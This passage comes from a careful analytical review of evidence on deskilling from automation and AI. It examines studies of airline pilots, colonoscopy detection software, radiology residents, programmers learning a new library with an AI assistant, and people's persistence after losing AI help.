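Pilots may also overrate the skill they have left. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five manoeuvres without a flight director, autothrottle or map. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence and 3 meant small errors, promptly corrected. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, from under 2.4 for holding (circling while waiting to land) to 3.2 for take-off. Yet all 30 had agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a sequence including a take-off with an engine failure, a landing approach and a missed approach on basic instruments alone.

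Gillen calls this "a false sense of confidence". That is partly fair, but a pilot who earns a 3 has still flown the manoeuvre, so he was right to say he could. Nearly 80% of the pilots also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined. They seem to have known about the decline but underestimated it, which is less worrying than the complete unawareness that Macnamara and colleagues feared among experts who use AI.

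### Planning a flight by hand

Before take-off, a pilot works out the heading, speed, flying time and fuel. This planning is closer to an analyst's job than steering is, and software now does most of it. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) tested whether using such software weakens pilots' planning skills. Volz and Michael Dorneich published the experiment as a journal article in 2020.

One of the problems shows what the work involves. A pilot wants to travel on a course of 300° at an airspeed of 165 knots, with a wind of 38 knots blowing from 240°. The wind comes from 60° to the left of her course, so it has two effects:

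sideways push = 38 × sin 60° ≈ 33 knots

headwind = 38 × cos 60° = 19 knots

To cancel the sideways push, she must point the aircraft left by the angle whose sine is 33/165, or about 11.5°, which makes her heading about 288.5°. Her ground speed is 165 × cos 11.5° − 19, or about 143 knots. A pilot who forgot the wind would expect to cover 330 nautical miles in two hours, but the flight would take about 2 hours and 19 minutes and use more fuel than planned.

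Pilots Volz interviewed said they estimate the answer themselves before letting software calculate it exactly. If the two answers differ widely, they look for a mistyped number or a template with the wrong figures for their aircraft. They thought novices should learn to calculate by hand first, because otherwise novices wouldn't notice when an answer looked wrong. Analysts who check a tool's output need the same kind of judgement.

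For the experiment, Volz taught 59 students with no experience of flight planning to solve planning problems with an E6-B, a hand-held circular calculator that pilots use. Once they had passed a practice test without errors, she randomly assigned them to three groups and tested them five times, two weeks apart. The manual group always used the E6-B. The automation group used it in the first and last sessions and a tablet version in between. The alternating group switched between the two. The students received no feedback. Of the 59, 46 completed all five sessions.

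The table shows the average share of correct answers, with tablet sessions in italics.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | *90%* | 45% | *95%* | 47% |
| Automation | 78% | *95%* | *97%* | *97%* | 37% |

Volz's study is close to the ideal test for deskilling. It reports an average drop of 40 percentage points in the automation group and 20 in the manual group, so the estimated effect of the tablet is −20 percentage points. The automation group also found the last session harder and spent 10 minutes on it, compared with 6.8 for the manual group. They weren't rushing, so lower effort is unlikely to explain their larger drop.

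The result is less solid than it looks. If the tablet made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 22 experiments, and the groups' scores in the last session alone did not differ significantly. The manual group lost most of its 20 points within the first two weeks, even though it used no automation. The students had only just learned the skill, like the volunteers in most studies of forgetting. The experiment also tested calculation, so it is a better guide to the accountants' depreciation schedules than to reading a DNA chart.

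The alternating group finished almost level with the manual group after only one extra session with the E6-B. This hints that occasional practice may preserve much of a skill, although the alternating group's decline did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

### What experienced pilots forget

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), studied which thinking skills fade in airline pilots. It compared eight pilots who were still flying, eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

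The pilots who had been away remembered the terrain around Phoenix and how an aircraft flies. They had more trouble remembering how the automation worked, such as which mode to select or where the computer displayed a figure they wanted. They also seemed slower to gather information, combine it and make estimates. One said he "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". Still, all 24 landed safely after a stable approach.

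These pilots had stopped flying altogether, so the study can't show what automation does to those who carry on. Half of the 24 entered a holding pattern into the computer incorrectly. The pilots still flying did no better, and without them as a comparison group the errors would have looked like forgetting. With only eight people in each group, the other differences are tentative too.

If the same pattern holds for analysts, an examiner returning after a year away might still understand how a phone stores messages but struggle to find the right setting in her software. She could look up the setting, but if she had become slower or worse at judging whether the answer is plausible, that would be harder to fix.

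### Rules that force practice

Aviation authorities have long assumed that skills fade without practice. Casner and colleagues explain that American pilots may still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but may go only six months without flying if they want to fly on instruments, which demands more thinking. Regulators have also responded to automation by encouraging manual flying. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that in 2013 the European regulator recommended including manual flying exercises in regular training. In 2017 the FAA advised airlines to let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical.

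These are recommendations. Airline pilots must pass regular checks, including simulator tests, but Leonidov writes that current rules don't specifically require manual practice between annual checks. The checks often focus on managing the automation and include only brief periods of manual flying. A pilot could therefore pass every year with little manual practice in between.

Leonidov proposes more frequent training and uses a formula for forgetting to work out how often pilots need it:

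R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R(t) is the skill left after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. He assumes that thinking skills fall by 30% in four months, which makes λ about 0.09. Skill would then drop below his minimum of 80% after about two and a half months. But he credits the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot at only one point in time and reported no such decline. More frequent practice may well be sensible, but this calculation can't establish how often pilots should practice.

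Most analysts have no equivalent of these checks. An examiner can work for years before anyone asks her to interpret a drive without her usual software. Pilots' thinking skills seemed weak despite regular simulator training, so the skills of analysts who have handed over a whole task could be weaker still. However, training has to match the skill. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training handled the three faults no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

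Other differences favour analysts. They usually have more time to find a mistake than a pilot with a false airspeed reading, and some, such as fingerprint examiners, still do the central part of the job themselves. Pilots using automation spend much of their time watching a system that hardly ever fails, which makes it easy to daydream. Their results are therefore a better guide to analysts who mostly approve finished answers than to those who still do the analysis themselves.

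## Doctors who search for polyps with AI

A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy gives up less of her work than a pilot who switches on the autopilot. She still steers the instrument and inspects the whole bowel while the software marks possible polyps, so she has less opportunity to lose her skills than the pilots or accountants had. Researchers can also measure her skill on real patients, because a clinic can switch the software off for a day and count the polyps its doctors find.

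### Boxes on a video

A colonoscope is a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The doctor pushes it to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while searching the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The doctor can usually remove these during the same examination.

Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, as Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. But the rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and in older people. Even a doctor who never missed an adenoma would have a low rate if all their patients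 were thirty years old.

Detection software analyses the video as the camera moves and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Some systems also make a sound. The doctor then decides whether the box contains a polyp, and often it contains only normal lining. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and 36.7% when they did not.

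### Four Polish centres

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced detection software as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the doctors did in roughly the three months before the software arrived with how well they did in the three months afterwards on days when it was off. It left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software so that the doctors could get used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

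| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they were before the doctors had AI (0.53 to 0.89). Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance.

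Budzyń and colleagues also concluded that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, randomised trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate how much the AI helps. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, in each trial, whether the doctors in the unaided group had also been using AI.

### What else changed that winter

The Polish study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that lowered detection that winter would look like an effect of the AI.

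The flow of patients did change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more polyps. But these figures exclude screening colonoscopies. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed time to examine people from their waiting lists. So the doctors were probably seeing different patients, but they may not have been any busier.

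The patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which would lower detection, and more of them were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which would raise it. Adjusting for both barely changed the result, so age and sex don't explain the fall, but other differences might. For 37% of the patients, the researchers didn't know why a doctor had ordered the colonoscopy. Zhou adds that the researchers don't make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the patients examined without AI in the second period.

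The results from days with the AI on also hint that the patients changed. In a randomised trial, this software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the Polish patients and doctors had stayed the same, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients on those days, but they found them in only 25.3%. Detection was therefore about a quarter lower than expected with the AI and about a fifth lower without it. This pattern would appear if fewer patients had adenomas. It could also appear if doctors searched less well, because the software can mark only what the doctor points the camera at. But if the doctors had merely become less watchful, the software's marks should have made up for some of that.

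The fall also varied widely between centres. The rates after the AI arrived follow from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues report for each centre:

| Centre | Before | Afterwards, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably been lucky as well as good, and its luck is unlikely to last. This could explain why rates fell furthest at the best centres, but it doesn't explain the overall fall well, because regression to the mean should also have raised the low rates at other centres, and those didn't rise.

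About two-thirds of the overall fall came from five of the 19 doctors. The rate for these five, the only women in the group, fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI may have affected female doctors more strongly, and call for further research. But a change in which patients the five women saw could also have had a large effect on the overall rate.

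*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a later Japanese study, describes the fall in detection in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced doctors. The Polish paper doesn't support this, because all 19 doctors were experienced and Budzyń and colleagues didn't break down the fall by experience. They did find that years since graduation did not predict detection.

Another objection is that the doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer. They found 0.062 per unaided examination before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the study a "contested first signal". They argue that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in advanced adenomas or in total adenomas per examination.

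This objection is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas found per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, although chance could explain it. Doctors found so few advanced adenomas, roughly 50 before and 40 afterwards, that the true rate of finding them could have fallen or risen by nearly half. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found that AI mainly helps doctors find very small adenomas, so doctors who had come to rely on it would probably start missing small ones first.

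### Lost skill or less effort?

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. The doctors used AI even less than three months suggests. On average, each performed about 39 of the AI-assisted examinations that the study counted, and almost as many without AI. In the experiments on forgetting, even people who stopped practising altogether took about six and a half months to lose half of the accuracy they had gained.

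Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This describes lower effort, although their paper's title refers to deskilling.

Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends drawing the tube back out. Those data would have helped to tell lower effort from lost skill, because doctors who take longer find more adenomas. If the Polish doctors had begun finishing two minutes sooner on days without AI, lower effort would be the natural explanation. Lost skill would be more plausible if they had taken just as long and still found fewer adenomas.

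The best evidence that AI changes how doctors search comes from an experiment with eye-tracking glasses. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, 11 experienced and 10 novices. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, but the software had drawn boxes in them by mistake. Everyone watched all the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the boxes and once without, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

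| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spot a polyp | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| Normal lining mistaken for a polyp | 4 cases | 6 cases |
| Distance the eyes travelled, all videos | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, videos with no polyp | 369 cm | 330 cm |

The software needed only 1.16 seconds to mark a polyp, but the viewers were no faster with its help and found no more polyps. Their eyes also moved less, especially in the videos without polyps, where they had to keep searching. Troya and colleagues suggest that the viewers were waiting for the software's box to appear. This would be risky in a real examination because the software misses some polyps.

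Budzyń and colleagues cite this experiment as support for their explanation, but it tracked people's eye movements while the AI was on, so it is evidence of complacency. Narrower searching would explain the Polish result only if doctors kept doing it on days when they knew that no boxes would appear, and nobody has tracked their eyes on those days. The viewers also couldn't steer the camera, which is a large part of searching a real bowel.

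In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call what happened "skill reallocation". They argue that when AI reliably watches for polyps, a doctor may watch less closely herself and spend more attention on exposing hidden parts of the lining or deciding which growths matter. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or is off.

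This is possible, but if so, doctors should get better at something else, and the Polish study didn't measure the things mentioned. It also doesn't explain why the doctors did worse on days without AI, when a doctor who had moved her attention elsewhere would have needed to move it back.

In another of the letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that AI may not help doctors find serrated polyps. The Polish detection rate did not include sessile serrated lesions, an important kind. In their joint reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that these lesions take more mental effort to find, so any deskilling might affect their detection more. They also call their study "hypothesis-generating" and say that researchers still have to find out whether the effect is real.

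### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for much longer. From January 2021 to December 2023, a Japanese hospital had detection software in half its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, leaving 2,356 in each group. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

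The researchers divided the doctors by how often they had found adenomas before the AI was introduced. Strong detectors had found them in at least 25% of patients, and weak detectors in fewer. The researchers then tracked each group with a running total, a method hospitals also use to follow trainees. The total rises when a doctor finds an adenoma, falls when she doesn't, and stays level if she finds them at the expected rate.

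Detection without AI did not decline in either group. According to the author commentary, the strong detectors kept improving and the weak ones showed no significant change. The improvement is less certain than the lack of a decline, because a rising total can also mean that a doctor's rate is steady but above the expected one. Still, some people selected for high scores would normally score lower later, so it is encouraging that the strong detectors didn't.

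The study has a weakness that is almost the reverse of the Polish study's. Doctors usually gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so nobody can tell how much its doctors would have improved anyway. The editorial on the study adds that it covered a single hospital and included no beginners, and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software.

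In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that the doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the group examined without AI. They suggested that the AI's boxes distract doctors, who then find trivial growths and miss dangerous ones. This explanation concerns how well doctors do with the AI on, so it isn't evidence for or against deskilling. But the difference in findings raises doubts about whether the two groups of patients were alike.

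The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports that doctors found 72 high-grade adenomas (the most abnormal kind) with AI and 79 without it, and 16 cancers with AI and 31 without it. It gives the share of high-grade adenomas as 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without it, but these percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, and doctors using AI found more small ones. As a share of patients, the figures are nearly the same, at 3.1% and 3.4%.

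The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 31 only about once in 25 tries. However, the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and an experienced doctor is unlikely to miss one that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen. The Japanese team thinks the patients more likely differed in some way that the matching didn't account for. That is plausible, but it also makes the main result less certain. If sicker patients tended to end up in the rooms without AI, doctors there would have found more adenomas without being any more skilled.

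### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because the Norwegian registry records this and it doesn't require a pathologist.

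| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Three of the experienced doctors had lower rates at the end and three had higher ones. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so their results are a poor test of whether people lose a skill they already have.

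For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been at the start, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish study's estimate of 0.69 but overlaps with the confidence interval for that estimate. It is also consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large lasting loss but weak evidence against a small one. Like the Polish study, it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

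### How the results might fit together

Pedersen and colleagues think they may have found no decline because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on some days and working without it on others. If doctors relax on days without AI because they have grown used to its help, the effect should fade once the AI is gone for good. This would fit lower effort better than lost skill. But the experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after those in the AI phase, so they may instead have lost some skill and relearned it.

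Timing can't explain the Japanese result in the same way, because those doctors also worked both with and without AI throughout. But the Polish study covered only the first few months. If detection drops when doctors start using AI and recovers as they get used to switching between working with and without it, a drop lasting a few months might not show up in a three-year record.

Polyp size may also matter. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing smaller ones, the Norwegian doctors could have missed them too without any change in their results.

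The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI too little to lose any skill. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors in the trial disliked the sound it made. A doctor who ignores the AI's boxes still has to search for polyps herself, but one who trusts them might change how she searches.

The AI may also have had little or no effect. Detection was unusually low on the Polish centres' AI days, the screening programme had been suspended, and the fall was concentrated in five doctors, so a change in patients is a serious possibility. If the AI did contribute, a drop in effort is more likely than forgetting, because the doctors had used it so little. The three studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors lose the ability to find polyps within a few months of starting to use AI, and they can't show what happens to doctors who use it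 for every examination for ten years.

### What other studies have measured

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in July and August 2026 for research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, and found direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. Sánchez chose the studies alone and didn't aim to include everything, and the review doesn't discuss the Japanese and Norwegian results. The evidence is therefore slightly better than the review suggests, but all three studies are about colonoscopy.

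The evidence from other specialties mostly concerns how doctors perform while using AI. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. In another experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Even the very experienced ones gave the right rating only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

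These are large effects, though both experiments included far more AI errors than readers would meet in practice. The effects show complacency and automation bias. The breast-screening readers could still find many of the same cancers when they worked alone, so they hadn't lost the skill.

There is even less evidence from other medical specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, found no direct evidence of deskilling among them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about how they perceive the risk, but their perceptions can't establish whether any of them has lost skill.

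A large American study nearly provided the missing comparison group. Dominitz and colleagues gave detection software to randomly selected hospitals run by the Veterans Health Administration. Detection rose among doctors of all skill levels, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. But the researchers couldn't compare unaided examinations at hospitals with and without the software, because they had no record of which examinations used it, as the American Gastroenterological Association reports in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Hospitals with the software may also have done few unaided examinations. About three-quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. A quarter worried about relying on it too much.

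Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which one group of doctors would use AI for several months while another worked without it, and then the groups would swap. No such trial appears to have reported results by early December 2026. Even a simpler trial comparing doctors who received AI with doctors who didn't would need about 1,700 unaided examinations from each group before the AI arrived and as many afterwards, or over 6,000 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of six points. It would need still more if doctors differed widely in how they responded. Researchers could begin to separate lost skill from lower effort if they also recorded withdrawal times and tracked the doctors' eyes on days without AI.

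## Trainees who learn with the tool

A first-year radiology resident who learns to read chest X-rays with the tool risks never learning to read them without it, a problem called never-skilling. She has no earlier skill to lose, so she should be compared with residents who trained without the tool.

Researchers must test both groups without the tool, because a good tool raises a beginner's score on the first day, before she has learned anything. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of how people use AI show what they produce with it but not whether they could later do the work alone. People often remember more when practice is harder, for example when they have to recall an answer or find their own mistake, even though they do worse at the time. Psychologists call these conditions "desirable difficulties", and a tool that removes them may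 also reduce how much trainees learn.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 software developers. All had used the programming language Python for over a year, and more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. But none had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

The researchers randomly gave half of the participants an AI assistant, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had access to their code and could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

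The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to a summary of the study published by the AI company Anthropic. The paper itself reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and if AI made no difference, chance would produce one at least that large in about 1 in 100 experiments. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second.

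The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked why code fails, narrower on questions about concepts, and narrowest on questions about what code does. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by making mistakes. Those participants typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI users, and had to work out what was wrong before they could continue. More of their errors also came from misunderstanding Trio. The researchers hadn't planned this breakdown by question type, so it is more tentative than the overall result. If the pattern holds, it is worrying, because someone who supervises AI-written code mainly needs to notice when the code is wrong.

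Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI users and identified six ways of working with the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
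| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so their scores don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. The highest score comes from two people. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the developers without AI, so the table gives little reason to think that even careful users learned more than they would have alone. Developers who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

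The AI users seem to have partly noticed the problem, although Macnamara and colleagues feared they would not. They rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and participants reported feeling "lazy" or still having gaps in their understanding.

Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so the main finding is somewhat more credible because it runs against the company's commercial interest. The idea that people can keep learning if they use an assistant well suits Anthropic better, and the evidence for it is weaker. Anthropic's summary recommends "learning modes" offered by AI companies, including its own.

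### Giving up sooner

A trainee who gets used to instant answers might also lose patience with hard problems. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chat assistant running GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

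The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results on the last three problems, which everyone did without AI. The last column gives the gap in problems solved, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: others | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
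| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 0.45 |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 0.20 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by asking it for the answers. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people with a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping also shrank, and could have been due to chance.

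Lower effort explains part of the gap. If the AI group had solved all the extra problems it skipped, the gap would have closed by about half in each experiment. The rest comes from problems that people tried and got wrong, perhaps because they had practised less or were trying less hard. Participants had little reason to try, because the researchers paid the same for right and wrong answers. A trainee facing an exam or treating a patient might persist longer.

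In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The hints may not be why they did better than those who asked for answers. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had no assistant, although both groups had done the practice problems alone. The most likely reason is that more capable or motivated people chose not to use it, and those who asked for hints may also have been more capable or motivated than those who asked for answers.

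These participants had learned fractions years earlier, so the experiments concern practising an old skill as much as learning a new one. The experiments are useful here mainly because the researchers randomly assigned who got the AI and tested people without it.

### Better scores with the tool on

Studies of trainee doctors seem more encouraging. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents at an Italian hospital to rate how badly COVID-19 had affected patients' lungs, from 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 chest X-rays without AI, 50 with AI suggestions available at the press of a button, and 50 with the suggestions always on display.

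With AI, the residents' scores were closer to those that five experienced radiologists had agreed on. Agreement among the residents also rose, from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 when its suggestions were always visible, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But people who all lean towards the same suggestion will agree more even if they learn nothing. The study didn't test the residents later without the AI, so it can't show whether they became better at reading X-rays.

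Savardi and colleagues also examined how residents scored when the AI was wrong. They treated this as a test of resistance to deskilling, though it is better described as a test for automation bias. When the AI's score was off by more than three points, the residents' scores were off by nearly three points on average. The residents weren't simply copying the AI's worst mistakes, but their average error still exceeded the two points that the experienced radiologists considered acceptable.

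The colonoscopy trials have a similar problem. In *Effect of Real-Time Computer-Aided Polyp Detection System (ENDO-AID) on Adenoma Detection* (Lau, Ho and colleagues, 2024), 22 endoscopists in training examined 766 patients, with or without detection software. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trainees were 29% more likely to find an adenoma in a patient when they had the software. With it, they also removed harmless tissue more often (52.1% against 35.0%).

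Lau's trial measured how trainees performed with the software, and its design would have hidden any learning. The researchers assigned patients, rather than trainees, to the software, so the same trainee could work both with and without it. A trainee who learned from the software would also have found more adenomas without it, which would have narrowed the difference between the two groups of patients.

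Altal and colleagues pooled this trial with four others, for a total of 3,158 patients. Trainees and less experienced doctors found adenomas in 46.2% of patients with the software and 38.2% without it. Altal and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that training with the software "produces more competent independent endoscopists".

One of the five trials, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, did assess trainees' competence. Six Japanese trainees received higher ratings for identifying abnormalities in the examinations where they used the software. But the software helped them identify these, so the ratings partly reflect the software's performance.

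AI can raise trainees' scores while they use it without teaching them anything, but reviews sometimes treat these aided scores as evidence of learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* cites a study in which trainees reached the correct diagnosis from brain scans 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it, and concludes that this highlights AI's educational potential.

### Endoscopists tested alone

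One study did measure trainee endoscopists without the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six doctors in Poland, three trained with detection software and three without it. Each had performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training.

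| Unaided result after training | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Found at least one sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly, and that even false alarms may have helped by making them look again. The longer withdrawal time fits this explanation, although the researchers lacked this measurement for 38% of the examinations.

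The result is less certain than it looks with 6,000 patients, because the study compared only three doctors with three others and nobody assigned them to their training at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of five points could easily reflect which doctors happened to be in each group. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The AI-trained doctors may also have had better teachers, since several mentors took part in the training.

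The study gives reason to doubt that every tool stops beginners from learning. Trainees using detection software still do most of the examination themselves, unlike the developers who had the assistant write everything.

### What helps trainees learn

Many of the encouraging results come from studies that tested trainees while they still had the tool. But results also vary among studies that tested people without it, so how trainees use the tool probably matters too.

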